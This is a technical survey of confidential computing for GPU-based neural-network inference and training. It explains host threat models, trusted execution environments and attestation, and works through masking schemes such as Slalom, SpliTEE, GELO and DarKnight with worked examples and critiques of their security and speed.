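# Confidential neural-network inference and training on GPUs: protecting model and data from the host

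## What the host can see, and what the schemes assume

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on them. Encryption already protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor can ordinarily compute only on readable data, so whoever controls the machine can read them too. For a neural network, the exposed data are the user's input, the network's answer, and the weights, which are the trained numbers that determine the network's behaviour and are often a trade secret. Most large networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which their users often rent from a cloud company. Protecting a network therefore means protecting the CPU, the GPU, and the wires between them.

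The *host* is the machine that contains the GPU, along with the software and people that control it. These include the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), the administrators and, in some threat models, people who can touch the hardware. A *threat model* is a statement of what an attacker can do, what must stay secret and which parts of the system the designers trust.

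### One request, from the network to the GPU and back

When a user sends a prompt to a large language model on a rented server, encryption hides the text while it crosses the network. The server's CPU then decrypts it into ordinary memory, where the serving software splits it into tokens, the word fragments that the model takes as input. The operating system, the hypervisor and any administrator who controls either can now read the prompt. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list the prompt, the answer and the model's weights among the data held in plaintext in host memory and on the links between chips. They also list someone with physical access and another customer on the same machine as possible readers, though the other customer would first have to break the isolation between virtual machines. As Forough, Kogias and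 Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a provider with hypervisor access can bypass the application's filters and access rules by reading memory directly.

The weights take the same route when the service starts. Software loads them from disk into CPU memory and copies them to GPU memory, where they stay. According to *CloakLM* (2026), common frameworks place them in large, contiguous regions and read them repeatedly in a predictable order, which improves speed but also makes the weights easier to steal.

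CPU and GPU exchange data over PCIe, the general-purpose link between a processor and its plug-in devices. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) describes how this works on NVIDIA's GPUs. The application calls a library, the CUDA runtime, which turns each call into commands, writes them into a buffer in CPU memory and updates a register on the GPU. A command processor on the GPU then fetches the commands. One kind of command tells a copy engine to move data, such as the tokens of a prompt, from CPU memory to GPU memory. Another launches a *kernel*, a function that many GPU threads execute at once, and carries the address of the kernel's code and its parameters. The GPU driver, which is part of the operating system, allocates GPU memory and writes the page tables, which determine what parts of that memory each program can access.

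The host can read or change the data in the transfer buffers. It can alter a command so that the GPU runs different code, read GPU memory directly through the PCIe connection, or edit the page tables so that its own program can access the victim's memory. Dividing the GPU among virtual machines does not prevent these attacks, since the hypervisor decides which virtual machine gets which share. Someone with a probe on the PCIe or memory bus can also record the traffic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that reconstructed deep-learning models this way.

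Once the tokens are in GPU memory, the model turns each into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A *linear layer* multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, giving y = xW. Non-linear steps come between the linear layers. One common kind replaces every negative number with zero. The multiplications account for nearly all the computation. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) found that the non-linear steps took about 1.5% of the computation on a single CPU thread for VGG16, an image-recognition network. Several schemes rely on this imbalance, since they need to move only the multiplications to an untrusted GPU. The values that one layer passes to the next are its *activations*. They depend on the prompt, so someone who has both the activations and the weights may be able to reconstruct the text.

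Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain an *attention* step that relates each token to the earlier ones. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives the standard formula, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Q, K and V (the queries, keys and values) are three sets of vectors that linear layers compute from the activations, d is the length of a key vector, and softmax turns scores into proportions. The product QKᵀ multiplies activations by other activations instead of by a fixed weight matrix, so a technique that works for linear layers does not automatically work for attention.

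The model handles a request in two phases. In *prefill* it processes the whole prompt in parallel, at a rate limited by the GPU's arithmetic speed. In *decode* it produces the answer one token at a time, and memory speed is the limit because the GPU must read the weights from memory again for each token. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of all earlier tokens, the GPU stores them in the *KV cache*. Its size is 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives a figure of about 40 GiB for a single request with a 128,000-token prompt to a model like Llama 3.1 70B. The cache is in effect a record of the conversation. Many serving systems keep it after the request ends, or move it to CPU memory or another machine, where an ordinary host can read it as easily as the prompt.

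A model too large for one GPU is split across several. Each GPU holds part of every weight matrix and computes part of every result. An *all-reduce* then adds up the parts and gives every GPU the total. These sums, which are also activations, travel over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs. The possible eavesdroppers in *CloakLM* include GPUs that share the link but take no part in the computation.

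After each decode step, the next token goes back over PCIe to the CPU, which turns the tokens into text and encrypts the answer for the user. An ordinary host also sees every kernel launch, and one decode step took about 181 of them in a test program that Asad and Grunseid built to imitate a 36-layer transformer.

### A training step

Training exposes more to the host than inference does. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) describes a workflow in which a program repeatedly fetches a batch of training examples, computes gradients from them and uses the gradients to update the model. To compute the gradients, the program first runs the *forward pass*, which is the same computation as inference. It then compares the output with the correct answer, and the *backward pass* carries the error from the last layer to the first, producing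 a gradient for every weight. Each gradient measures how much the error would change if that weight changed. The update subtracts a small multiple of each gradient from its weight.

For a linear layer y = xW, the weight gradient is xᵀδ, where δ is the error that reaches the layer's output. Because the layer's input x is a factor in the gradient, gradients can reveal training examples and need to be hidden along with the data. The activations must also stay in memory until the backward pass has used them. An ordinary host can therefore read the training data, activations, gradients and each successive version of the weights. If several GPUs share a batch, the gradients also cross NVLink in an all-reduce.

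### Trusted execution environments, attestation and authenticated encryption

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a region of a processor where the hardware protects code and data from the rest of the machine. The usual definition comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. It says that outsiders cannot view or change data in use inside the TEE, and cannot change its code. These outsiders include the operating system, the hypervisor and the machine's owner.

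CPUs offer two main kinds of trusted execution environment. Intel's SGX creates an *enclave*, which holds all or part of one application. The processor blocks all other software from the enclave's memory and encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to the memory modules. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a *confidential virtual machine* (CVM), by encrypting its memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the secrecy guarantee to hold. It can be much smaller for an enclave than for a CVM, which includes a complete operating system, but existing programs run in a CVM without changes.

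*Attestation* lets a remote user check such an environment before sending it secrets. The hardware produces a report with the processor model, the firmware version and a hash of the software it loaded, and signs it with a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. The report can also carry a key for an encrypted connection, so that the user's secrets go only to the software that the report describes. However, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the hash does not cover memory pages that the software adds after startup. Cloud companies also put their own firmware into customers' CVMs, often without letting customers inspect it. ANSSI concluded that users of current cloud CVMs could not verify the whole chain from startup to application.

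Data outside the protected region needs encryption that also detects changes, usually AES-GCM. The sender encrypts each message with a secret key and a number it never reuses, and attaches a short tag that depends on the whole message. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if a single bit differs. An eavesdropper can still learn the message's length and when it was sent.

A peripheral device cannot read a CVM's private memory, so the CVM encrypts outgoing data and places it in a *staging buffer*, unprotected memory that the device can access. This is enough for a disk or a network card, which only stores or forwards the ciphertext, but a GPU has to compute with the data. Gu and colleagues explain that code and data must end up in plaintext in GPU memory, which a CPU's TEE does not cover.

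### Why not run everything on the CPU?

The simplest design runs the entire network in an enclave or CVM, without the GPU. The user attests the enclave or CVM and opens an encrypted connection to it. Tramèr and Boneh use this design as their baseline. It hides the input and weights from the host and protects the result from tampering, but it is slow. In 2018 SGX had 128 MB of protected memory, while the weights of VGG16 alone took up about 550 MB, so the processor kept encrypting pages, moving them out and fetching them back. An unprotected GPU was at least fifty times as fast.

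The memory limit has since gone. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran complete Llama 2 models inside Intel's TEEs. On one processor socket, SGX reduced the throughput of the 7-billion-parameter model by about 5 to 6% and TDX by about 5 to 11%, compared with the same CPU without protection. So most of the remaining gap comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. By Li and colleagues' figures, GPU memory delivers roughly 1 to 5 terabytes per second, and CPU memory tens to hundreds of gigabytes per second. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 140 GB of weights at 16 bits each. Decoding a single request requires reading all of them for every token, which takes about 47 milliseconds at 3 terabytes per second and almost half a second at 300 gigabytes per second. This rough estimate agrees with Chrapek and colleagues' measurements, in which the 70-billion-parameter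 model under TDX missed their target of 200 milliseconds per token, which they based on human reading speed. A CPU may well be good enough for small models and light loads. Large models need the GPU, and the difficulty is then to use it without showing the host what it computes.

### Four questions about any scheme

To assess a claim that a scheme keeps a neural network confidential, a reader needs to know what the scheme hides, from whom, and whether it assumes the attacker can tamper with the computation or physically access the hardware.

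A scheme can protect one of the inputs, weights or training data while exposing another. In *SpliTEE* (2026), for example, the provider owns the model and runs it on its own server, so only the prompt needs to be hidden from the provider. The weights are safe from users because users never receive them.

Duy and colleagues distinguish the owners of the data, the model and the machine. What has to be hidden, and from whom, depends on the deployment. A hospital that runs its own model in the cloud wants to hide everything from the cloud operator. A company that installs its model on a customer's machine has to hide only the weights, since the customer supplies the inputs. When a provider serves its own model, as in *SpliTEE*, the model owner should not see the prompts. ANSSI adds a fourth party, the chip manufacturer, whom every TEE user has to trust.

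Some schemes assume an "honest-but-curious" attacker, who carries out the computation as agreed but tries to learn from the data it sees. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) assumes this of both the cloud provider and the client, who may try to learn the weights. *SpliTEE* likewise assumes that the GPU computes correctly, while the provider can see everything it does. NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues reconstruct it, assumes a stronger attacker, who can change traffic between the CPU and GPU, replace the GPU's firmware and reassign the GPU to another CVM.

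Tampering can also make the output wrong, even if the data stay secret. Tramèr and Boneh define integrity as a bound on the probability that the user accepts a wrong output. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting them, hides the data but does not by itself assure the user that the server performed the right operations. A scheme that keeps data secret from someone who only watches may not keep them secret from someone who tampers, since an altered program inside a TEE could send the data out.

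Sources disagree on whether the threat model should include physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes basic ones, such as monitoring a bus or plugging a hostile device into a port, and excludes only long or invasive ones, such as scraping a chip open. According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024), most designs for GPU TEEs also account for an attacker who listens on PCIe. But ANSSI writes that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets altogether, and it advises anyone who fears a targeted attack by the cloud provider to choose a provider they trust or use their own hardware. That advice seems sound, since a cloud operator owns the building and has time to open the case. GPU memory may be less exposed because it sits in the same package as the GPU chip. Volos and colleagues consider it extremely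 hard to tap, although *CloakLM* still treats probing it as a way to steal weights.

Almost all of these threat models exclude availability. None of the hardware guarantees it, because whoever controls the host can switch the hardware off. Designers also commonly exclude *side channels*, which leak information through timing, sizes, access patterns or power even though the content stays encrypted. For example, if a routine takes longer to process a 1 than a 0 in a secret key, anyone who can time the routine can learn something about the key.

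Secrecy from the host also doesn't prevent a model from leaking information to its own users. A user who sends enough queries can approximate the weights from the answers, an attack that *SpliTEE* explicitly treats as out of scope. Queries can also extract training data, which Chrapek and colleagues say might include names, addresses and full medical histories. Limiting leaks of training data requires other methods, such as differential privacy, which restricts how much any one person's record can influence an algorithm's output.

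## Slalom: masking the data sent to an untrusted GPU

Slalom splits a neural network between an enclave and an ordinary GPU in the same machine. The enclave receives the user's input and computes the non-linear steps. It leaves the matrix multiplications to the GPU, but first adds secret random numbers to the data so that the GPU handles only values that look random. Tramèr and Boneh, who presented the scheme in 2019, assume that everything outside the enclave may be hostile, so the enclave also checks every product that the GPU returns.

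### Adding and removing the mask

The scheme works because multiplication by a fixed matrix is linear, so (x + r)W = xW + rW. For each linear layer, the enclave draws a random vector r, the *mask*, and computes u = rW before any user data arrive. Given the layer's input x, it sends x + r to the GPU, receives (x + r)W and subtracts u to get xW. It then applies the non-linear step itself and uses a new mask for the next layer.

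The mask hides x completely only if every value of x + r is equally likely, whatever x is. That is impossible with real numbers because no uniform distribution covers all of them. Slalom therefore works with integers modulo a prime p, where sums wrap around, so adding a uniformly random r to any x gives a uniformly random result. In practice the enclave generates r from a short secret seed, so the secrecy depends on the strength of the random-number generator.

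Slalom converts the network's numbers to integers by multiplying each by 2⁸ and rounding, a step called *quantization*. An activation of 0.75 becomes 192, and a weight of −0.5 becomes −128, which is p − 128 in modular arithmetic. Their product is −24,576. Dividing by 2⁸ gives −96, which represents −0.375, the correct product. Slalom uses p = 2²⁴ − 3, which is large enough for the values in the tested networks and small enough for single-precision floating-point numbers to represent every integer up to p exactly. Products of masked values are much larger, so the GPU must compute them in double precision, which is slower.

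As a small example modulo 101, suppose the input is x = (3, 5), the weights are W = [[2, 1], [4, 3]] and the mask is r = (40, 70). The enclave computes u = rW = (360, 250) in advance, which is (57, 48) modulo 101. It later sends x + r = (43, 75) to the GPU, which multiplies it by W and gets (386, 268), or (83, 66) modulo 101. The enclave subtracts u and gets (26, 18), which equals xW. Someone who sees only (43, 75) cannot rule out any input, since each possible input corresponds to exactly one mask.

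A mask can be used safely only once. Suppose the enclave used the same r for a second input, (10, 5). The GPU would receive (50, 75), and subtracting the earlier (43, 75) would give (7, 0), the difference between the two inputs. Anyone who knew one input could then compute the other. Later attacks on schemes that hide weights showed that combining masks from a small stored set to make new ones is also unsafe.

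Each inference therefore needs a new u for every layer. The enclave cannot have the GPU compute rW without revealing r, so it does the multiplication itself. This means it still computes all the network's linear layers once per inference, but in advance. Tramèr and Boneh consider this *offline phase* practical when requests arrive at irregular intervals but need fast processing. A service under constant load would use up its masks and slow down to the enclave's own speed. The layers of VGG16 have 13.6 million outputs in total, so the u vectors for a single image take about 54 MB at four bytes per number. The enclave encrypts them and keeps them in ordinary memory or on disk.

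### Checking the GPU's answer

The enclave could detect a wrong result by repeating the multiplication, but then it would not need the GPU. Slalom instead uses a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The enclave picks a secret random vector s with one entry per output and computes Ws once. If the unmasked result y really equals xW, then

y·s = x·(Ws).

The enclave calculates both sides and stops if they differ. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the check takes 8,192 multiplications instead of about 16.8 million.

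Let e = y − xW be the error in y. The two sides of the test differ by e·s, so a wrong y passes only if e·s is zero. If y is wrong, at least one entry of e, say eⱼ, is not zero. Because p is prime, only one value of sⱼ then makes e·s zero, whatever the other entries of s are. If the enclave draws each entry of s from a set S, a wrong y passes with probability at most 1/|S|. With k independent vectors the probability is at most 1/|S|ᵏ, and over n layers it is at most n/|S|ᵏ. Slalom uses two vectors with entries between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹. For a network of 50 layers, a cheating host's chance of passing is at most about 1 in 22 billion.

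If s = (7, 9) in the example, then Ws = (23, 55). For the correct result (26, 18), both sides are 344, or 41 modulo 101. If the host changes the result to (27, 18), the left side becomes 351, or 48, and the enclave rejects it. A host that knew s could change the result to (35, 11) instead, which would pass because the left side is again 41. But s never leaves the enclave, so the enclave can reuse it for other layers and inputs, which it can't do with r. Reusing s also saves memory during inference, because the enclave can store Ws instead of W. For VGG16, this reduces 550 MB to 36 MB, which fits into the protected memory SGX had at the time.

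### What Slalom gained, and what it leaves exposed

Tramèr and Boneh ran the enclave on a single thread of a desktop processor with SGX, next to an NVIDIA TITAN XP GPU, and compared each network's speed with that of the same network running entirely in the enclave. VGG16 ran up to 20.3 times as fast as this baseline with checking alone, and 10.7 times as fast with checking and masks. MobileNet, which is designed to do little computation per layer, gained less. The standard version ran 3.6 times as fast with checking alone. A variant with fewer non-linear steps ran 6.4 times as fast with checking alone and 4.1 times as fast with both. ResNets, a family of deeper image-recognition networks, ran 6.6 to 14.4 times as fast with checking alone and 4.4 to 9.0 times as fast with both. The masked ResNet runs did all the necessary operations but used improperly constructed correction vectors, so only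 their timings are valid.

None of these figures includes the offline phase. Since the bare GPU was at least fifty times as fast as the enclave, even VGG16 with both protections reached at most about a fifth of the GPU's speed. The GPU's computation took at most 10% of the running time, and most of the rest went to masking, unmasking and checking inside the enclave. One VGG16 inference moves over 50 MB between the enclave and the GPU, which is tolerable within one machine but would be far too much across the internet.

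Quantization reduced accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the share of correct first guesses fell from 71.0% to 70.6% for VGG16, from 70.7% to 70.5% for MobileNet and from 76.9% to 76.4% for the 50-layer ResNet.

Slalom's main limitation is that the host sees the weights, because the GPU needs W in plaintext to multiply by it. Slalom therefore suits a cloud company that serves its own model, or anyone who uses a public one. It doesn't protect a customer's secret model on a rented machine, whereas the slow baseline would hide it. Training is also a problem, because every update to W makes the prepared u vectors useless.

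### Why transformers are harder

Slalom needs one factor of each product to be known in advance. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the prompt. If the enclave masks the queries Q with R and the keys K with T, the GPU returns

(Q + R)(K + T)ᵀ = QKᵀ + QTᵀ + RKᵀ + RTᵀ.

The enclave can compute only the last term ahead of time. The two middle terms contain secret data, and each takes as many multiplications as QKᵀ itself, so the enclave would do more work than if it computed attention without the GPU.

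Most schemes therefore keep attention in the TEE. *Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEEs and Crypto-protected Accelerators* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, TwinShield, which sends both attention and softmax to the GPU. The GPU does about 87% of the computation, and the system runs 4.0 to 6.1 times as fast as previous approaches. But according to *SpliTEE*, TwinShield hides the non-linear part by multiplying values by secret factors and shuffling them, with no proof that this combination is secure.

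The amount of data is another difficulty. Attention produces a score for every pair of tokens, so a 6,000-token prompt gives a matrix of 36 million scores for each *attention head*, one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a Slalom-style split that sent the attention products to the GPU and computed softmax in the TEE. The split was meant only to detect tampering, so it needed no masks, but moving the matrices and computing softmax still became major parts of the delay as prompts grew. The paper's own system avoids this by letting the GPU compute softmax on unmasked data and having the TEE check the result. When generating 10,000 tokens, this system was 3.9 to 5.4 times as fast as the Slalom-style split and 2.2 to 3.2 times as fast as doing the protected computation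 entirely in the TEE, so the split was slower than not using the GPU at all.

Fresh masks also require much more data for language models, because every token passes through every linear layer and needs a new mask in each. Llama-3.2-3B, the model that *SpliTEE* mainly uses, has 28 layers. Two of the matrices in each layer have 8,192 outputs, and the final step has one output for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. The corrections for these matrices alone total about 590,000 numbers, or 2.3 MB, per generated token. An 800-token answer would use up almost 2 GB.

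The alternative is to compute the corrections as needed. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured this for LLaMA-3 8B in an SGX enclave. Their system hides weights rather than prompts, but it has to calculate rW in the same way. With fresh masks, the first token of the answer to a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds. Mixing the masks from a small precomputed set reduced this to 3.61 seconds, but that shortcut turned out to be insecure.

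### How large the gap between CPU and GPU is now

In *SpliTEE*'s tests with answers of up to 800 tokens, a GPU was 10 to 27 times as fast as a confidential virtual machine under Intel TDX. On average, the virtual machine took 14 times as long as the GPU, and the same CPU without protection took 13 times as long, which fits the small overheads that Chrapek and colleagues measured.

The GPU's speed advantage over a CPU depends on the kind of work. By Chen and colleagues' figures, NVIDIA's H20 GPU performs over 145 trillion operations per second and a modern server CPU around 1.2 trillion, a ratio of about 120. The ratio of their memory speeds is only eight. Prefill is limited by arithmetic, so it should gain far more from a GPU than decode.

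### SpliTEE: noise in place of exact masks

*SpliTEE*, a September 2026 paper from Macquarie University, keeps Slalom's division of labour but drops the modular arithmetic. A TDX virtual machine adds normally distributed noise η to an activation x, the GPU computes W(x + η), and the virtual machine subtracts a precomputed Wη. All values stay in floating point, which language models normally use. *SpliTEE* assumes an honest-but-curious provider, so it omits Freivalds' check and would not detect a provider that tampered with results.

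The noise has to be large enough to cover the difference between any two activations possible at that point in the network. *SpliTEE* calls the largest possible difference the *sensitivity*, Δ, and proves upper bounds for it. Before most of its large multiplications, a transformer rescales each activation vector to a length of at most √d, where d is the number of entries, and multiplies the entries by learned factors α. Two such vectors can differ by at most 2√d·‖α‖₄, where ‖α‖₄ is the fourth root of the sum of αᵢ⁴. The noise has a standard deviation of Δ/ε in each entry, so a smaller ε means more noise.

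This masking gives a form of differential privacy. Distinguishing two possible tokens from one masked vector is at least as hard as distinguishing two normal distributions whose means are ε standard deviations apart. With ε = 1, an attacker who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would detect a real difference at most about 26% of the time.

The guarantee weakens as the GPU receives more vectors. Under the composition rule that *SpliTEE* uses, N vectors with the same ε give a total of √N·ε. A 100-token prompt produces at least three masked vectors per token in each of 28 layers, or at least 8,400 in total. With ε = 1, 8,400 vectors give a total of about 92, and two distributions that far apart are trivial to distinguish. *SpliTEE* acknowledges that a full count should include every operation, layer and generated token, but it limits its guarantee to one operation because covering them all would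 require an overwhelming amount of noise. The proof therefore does not cover a whole conversation, and the evidence for the scheme is largely experimental.

In those experiments, an attacker trained a language model to reconstruct prompts from the data on the GPU. Without noise, about 72% of the tokens it produced appeared in the original prompt, and the meaning was largely intact. With ε = 1, the figure fell to 13%, below the 22% overlap between unrelated prompts. Reconstruction still failed at ε = 1,000 and succeeded only at ε = 2,500, so *SpliTEE* suggests that less noise might be enough.

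A less reassuring explanation is that the attack was weak. The activation entering the first layer's multiplications depends only on the token, so a provider can compute all 128,256 possible vectors and pick the one closest to the masked vector. If the factors α are of similar size, two typical vectors differ by roughly a tenth of the worst-case bound. At ε = 1,000 they would be tens of standard deviations apart, and the closest match should almost always be right. At ε = 1 the provider would learn very little from one vector this way. But the tested attacks used data from only one layer at a time, so they do not show how much a provider could learn by combining data from all the layers.

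The gain in speed is modest. For Llama-3.2-3B, the protected split took on average 8.4 times as long as the GPU alone, compared with 14 times for TDX. Qwen3-4B took almost 83 seconds to process 800 tokens under TDX and up to 36 seconds with the split. *SpliTEE* was at most 43% faster than its own adaptation of Slalom to language models, which omitted the integrity check.

Noise also affects the generated text, because floating-point numbers have limited digits. With seven digits, 1.234567 + 100,000 becomes 100,001.2, and subtracting 100,000 leaves only 1.2. *SpliTEE* keeps one multiplication per layer in the virtual machine because masking it required too much noise. To measure how masking the other multiplications affects the output, *SpliTEE* generated 200 tokens for each of 100 prompts, always choosing the most likely next token, and compared the answers with those of the unprotected model.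 All the answers were identical at ε = 10, and 84% were identical at ε = 1. With much stronger noise (an average ε of 0.08), only 10% were identical, though a measure of similarity in meaning was still 96%.

None of the adapted Slalom's answers matched exactly, and their similarity in meaning was 93%. This test is stricter than the image tests, where Slalom's losses were small, because a language model makes 200 choices in a row instead of an image classifier's one, and a single different token can change all the later ones.

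### Other ways to hide a prompt

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* proposes Talaria, a system in which the client controls the confidential virtual machine and must not learn the weights W. The virtual machine therefore can't compute corrections itself. It sends the GPU a matrix B with m random rows and gets BW back. For each token, it draws m secret coefficients c, adds cB as the mask, and subtracts c(BW) from the GPU's result. In tests, attackers recovered an average of 1.34% of tokens, down from over 97.5% without masks.

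The design has a serious weakness, however, because the cloud can remove part of the mask. The cloud knows B, and m has to be smaller than the vector length d, since otherwise the client could solve for W. The cloud can therefore find d − m independent vectors v that are perpendicular to every row of B. For each of these, (x + cB)·v = x·v, so the mask disappears. At the first layer, a few such values should be enough to identify the token. The paper describes its masks as random over the full space, but its formula confines them to a smaller subspace that the cloud knows. Increasing m would hide more of the prompt but expose more of the weights to the client.

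*STIP* (2026) shuffles the entries of the user's data into a secret order and rearranges the weights to match. Belikov and Fedotov (2026) point out in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* that this fails for models with public weights, because anyone can work out the order by comparing the original weights with the rearranged ones.

The GELO scheme mixes tokens with each other. If H is a matrix with one row per token, the TEE draws a new secret invertible matrix A for each batch and sends AH to the GPU. The GPU returns AHW, and the TEE multiplies by A⁻¹ to get HW. Because A and W are on opposite sides of H, the TEE never has to compute a product like rW, so there is no offline phase. The TEE here is a confidential GPU that passes some of its work to cheaper, unprotected GPUs.

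The fastest choice for A in GELO is an orthogonal matrix, whose inverse is Aᵀ, but it lets the GPU compute (AH)ᵀ(AH) = HᵀH, which shows how the entries of the activations vary together. Belikov and Fedotov suggest using a different kind of matrix or adding about 5% more rows, filled with large random values. With such defences, their statistical attacks and a trained model with 60 million parameters failed to undo the mixing.

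But no invertible A changes the space that the rows of H span. If the batch has fewer rows than each row has entries, an attacker who knows the weights can compute the activations for a guessed text and test whether they lie in that space. In principle, the attacker could extend a correct guess one token at a time, though rounding errors would make the test less reliable. In a small benchmark on Llama 2 7B, the mixing increased computing time by about 20 to 30%. In an unoptimized prototype that used a remote GPU, most of the delay came from moving the data.

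## DarKnight and Goten: training on masked data

Slalom's precomputed corrections, u = rW, are valid only while W stays the same. In training, W changes after every batch, so the enclave would subtract r times the old weights from a result that contains r times the new ones. Recomputing u after each update would take the enclave as much computation as computing the layer itself.

In the backward pass, as in attention, the enclave knows neither factor of the product beforehand. If it sends x + r to get the weight gradient xᵀδ, the GPU returns xᵀδ + rᵀδ. The enclave can't compute rᵀδ in advance, because the error δ does not exist until the forward pass finishes.

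Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem. They note that the stored products Ws for Freivalds' check also become invalid when W changes, and suggest using very large batches that the enclave could verify together. Slalom's fixed scale of 2⁸ would also be inadequate, because weights vary too much in size during training. Two systems published in 2021, DarKnight and Goten, avoid the problem of stale masks by using several GPUs and assuming that the people who control them do not all collude.

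### DarKnight: mixing several inputs

*DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) has the GPUs compute rW too, in a form that does not reveal r. The enclave takes K inputs and one random vector r and forms K + 1 different combinations of them, using secret random coefficients. It sends each combination to a different GPU, which multiplies it by W. The enclave then solves the resulting K + 1 linear equations for the K products it wants and for rW, which it discards. DarKnight has no offline phase, but the GPUs must do one extra multiplication by W for every K inputs.

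A toy case with two inputs can reuse W = [[2, 1], [4, 3]], x₁ = (3, 5) and r = (40, 70) from the Slalom example, all modulo 101. Let the second input be x₂ = (10, 5).

| GPU | Combination | Data received | Result returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x̄₁ = x₁ + x₂ + r | (53, 80) | (22, 91) |
| 2 | x̄₂ = x₁ + 2x₂ + r | (63, 85) | (62, 15) |
| 3 | x̄₃ = 2x₁ + x₂ + r | (56, 85) | (48, 8) |

The enclave subtracts GPU 1's result from GPU 3's to get x₁W = (26, 18), and from GPU 2's to get x₂W = (40, 25). With random coefficients, the enclave has to invert a matrix instead, which takes negligible compute because the matrix has only K + 1 rows.

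Each GPU receives one combination, and every combination contains r. Since r is uniformly random modulo a prime (2²⁵ − 39 in DarKnight), a single combination is independent of the inputs. The first version, *DarKnight* (2020), guaranteed only that a one-megapixel image would leak at most one bit.

For the backward pass, each GPU keeps the combination that it received in the forward pass. Training does not need a separate gradient for each example, only their sum, and DarKnight takes advantage of this. In the toy case, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the errors for the two examples. GPU 1 computes x̄₁ᵀ(δ₁ + δ₂), GPU 2 computes x̄₂ᵀδ₂ and GPU 3 computes x̄₃ᵀδ₁. The enclave adds the results from GPUs 2 and 3 and subtracts the one from GPU 1:

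x̄₃ᵀδ₁ + x̄₂ᵀδ₂ − x̄₁ᵀ(δ₁ + δ₂) = (x̄₃ − x̄₁)ᵀδ₁ + (x̄₂ − x̄₁)ᵀδ₂ = x₁ᵀδ₁ + x₂ᵀδ₂.

The noise cancels, and the enclave never has to compute rᵀδ. In the general scheme, the enclave chooses the coefficients so that only the sum remains.

### Collusion, tampering and what the GPUs still learn

If GPUs 1 and 2 compare their data, they can subtract (53, 80) from (63, 85) to get x₂ = (10, 5). DarKnight can resist M cooperating GPUs by mixing in M noise vectors, which requires K + M GPUs. Detecting tampering requires one more, so the total number of GPUs, K′, must be at least K + M + 1. Protecting two inputs against any two cooperating GPUs while detecting tampering therefore requires five GPUs.

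DarKnight's guarantee fails if all the GPUs cooperate, so it doesn't protect a customer from a cloud company that controls all of them. Hashemi and colleagues assume that attackers control only some of the cloud's machines, and suggest renting GPUs in different regions or from different providers. This assumption is a serious restriction, because the host of a single server sees the data sent to every GPU in it.

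To detect tampering, the enclave sends one extra combination, which gives it one more equation than it needs. In the toy case, a fourth GPU could receive x₁ + x₂ + 2r. This equals 4x̄₁ − x̄₂ − x̄₃, so the fourth result must equal the same combination of the other three results, (79, 38). If one GPU returns a wrong value, the two won't match. Several GPUs could make their errors cancel only if they knew how the enclave chose the coefficients. Unlike the stored values in Slalom's check, this redundancy still works after W changes.

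The GPUs see the weights in plaintext, as in Slalom, and they also see δ. Hashemi and colleagues' claim that δ contains no sensitive information about the input is doubtful. In a classifier trained with the usual loss function, δ at the last layer is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct class, so its only negative entry marks the label. In earlier layers, δ is zero wherever the non-linear step replaced a negative number with zero, so a GPU can learn the signs of many intermediate values. The secrecy proof covers the combinations of inputs but not δ.

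Weight updates can also reveal training data. Hashemi and colleagues treat this as a side channel outside their threat model, but they reduce the leakage by adding up the updates from many small groups of inputs before releasing the total. The enclave can't hold all these updates at once, so it encrypts them, moves them to ordinary memory and later reloads them piece by piece.

### How fast DarKnight trains

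Hashemi and colleagues trained three image-recognition networks on a server with an SGX processor and NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti GPUs. They measured speed on ImageNet with K = 2 and three GPUs, and compared it with training in the enclave alone and on three unprotected GPUs. The speed-ups over the enclave in this table come from dividing one of their two comparisons with unprotected GPUs by the other.

| Network | Parameters | Speed-up over the enclave alone | Slowdown against three unprotected GPUs |
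|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 11.4× | 23.9× |
| ResNet50 | 23 million | 5.3× | 41.0× |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.4 million | 2.9× | 27.5× |

The average speed-up is about 6.5. These figures are for a version that prepares the next inputs while the GPUs work. Without this overlap, GPU computation took only 4 to 6% of the time. ResNet50 spent 75% of its time on non-linear steps in the enclave, largely on batch normalization, which rescales activations using averages over the batch. Faster GPUs would hardly help such a network. Enclave memory was another bottleneck. Mixing four inputs at a time worked best, and larger groups slowed the system down.

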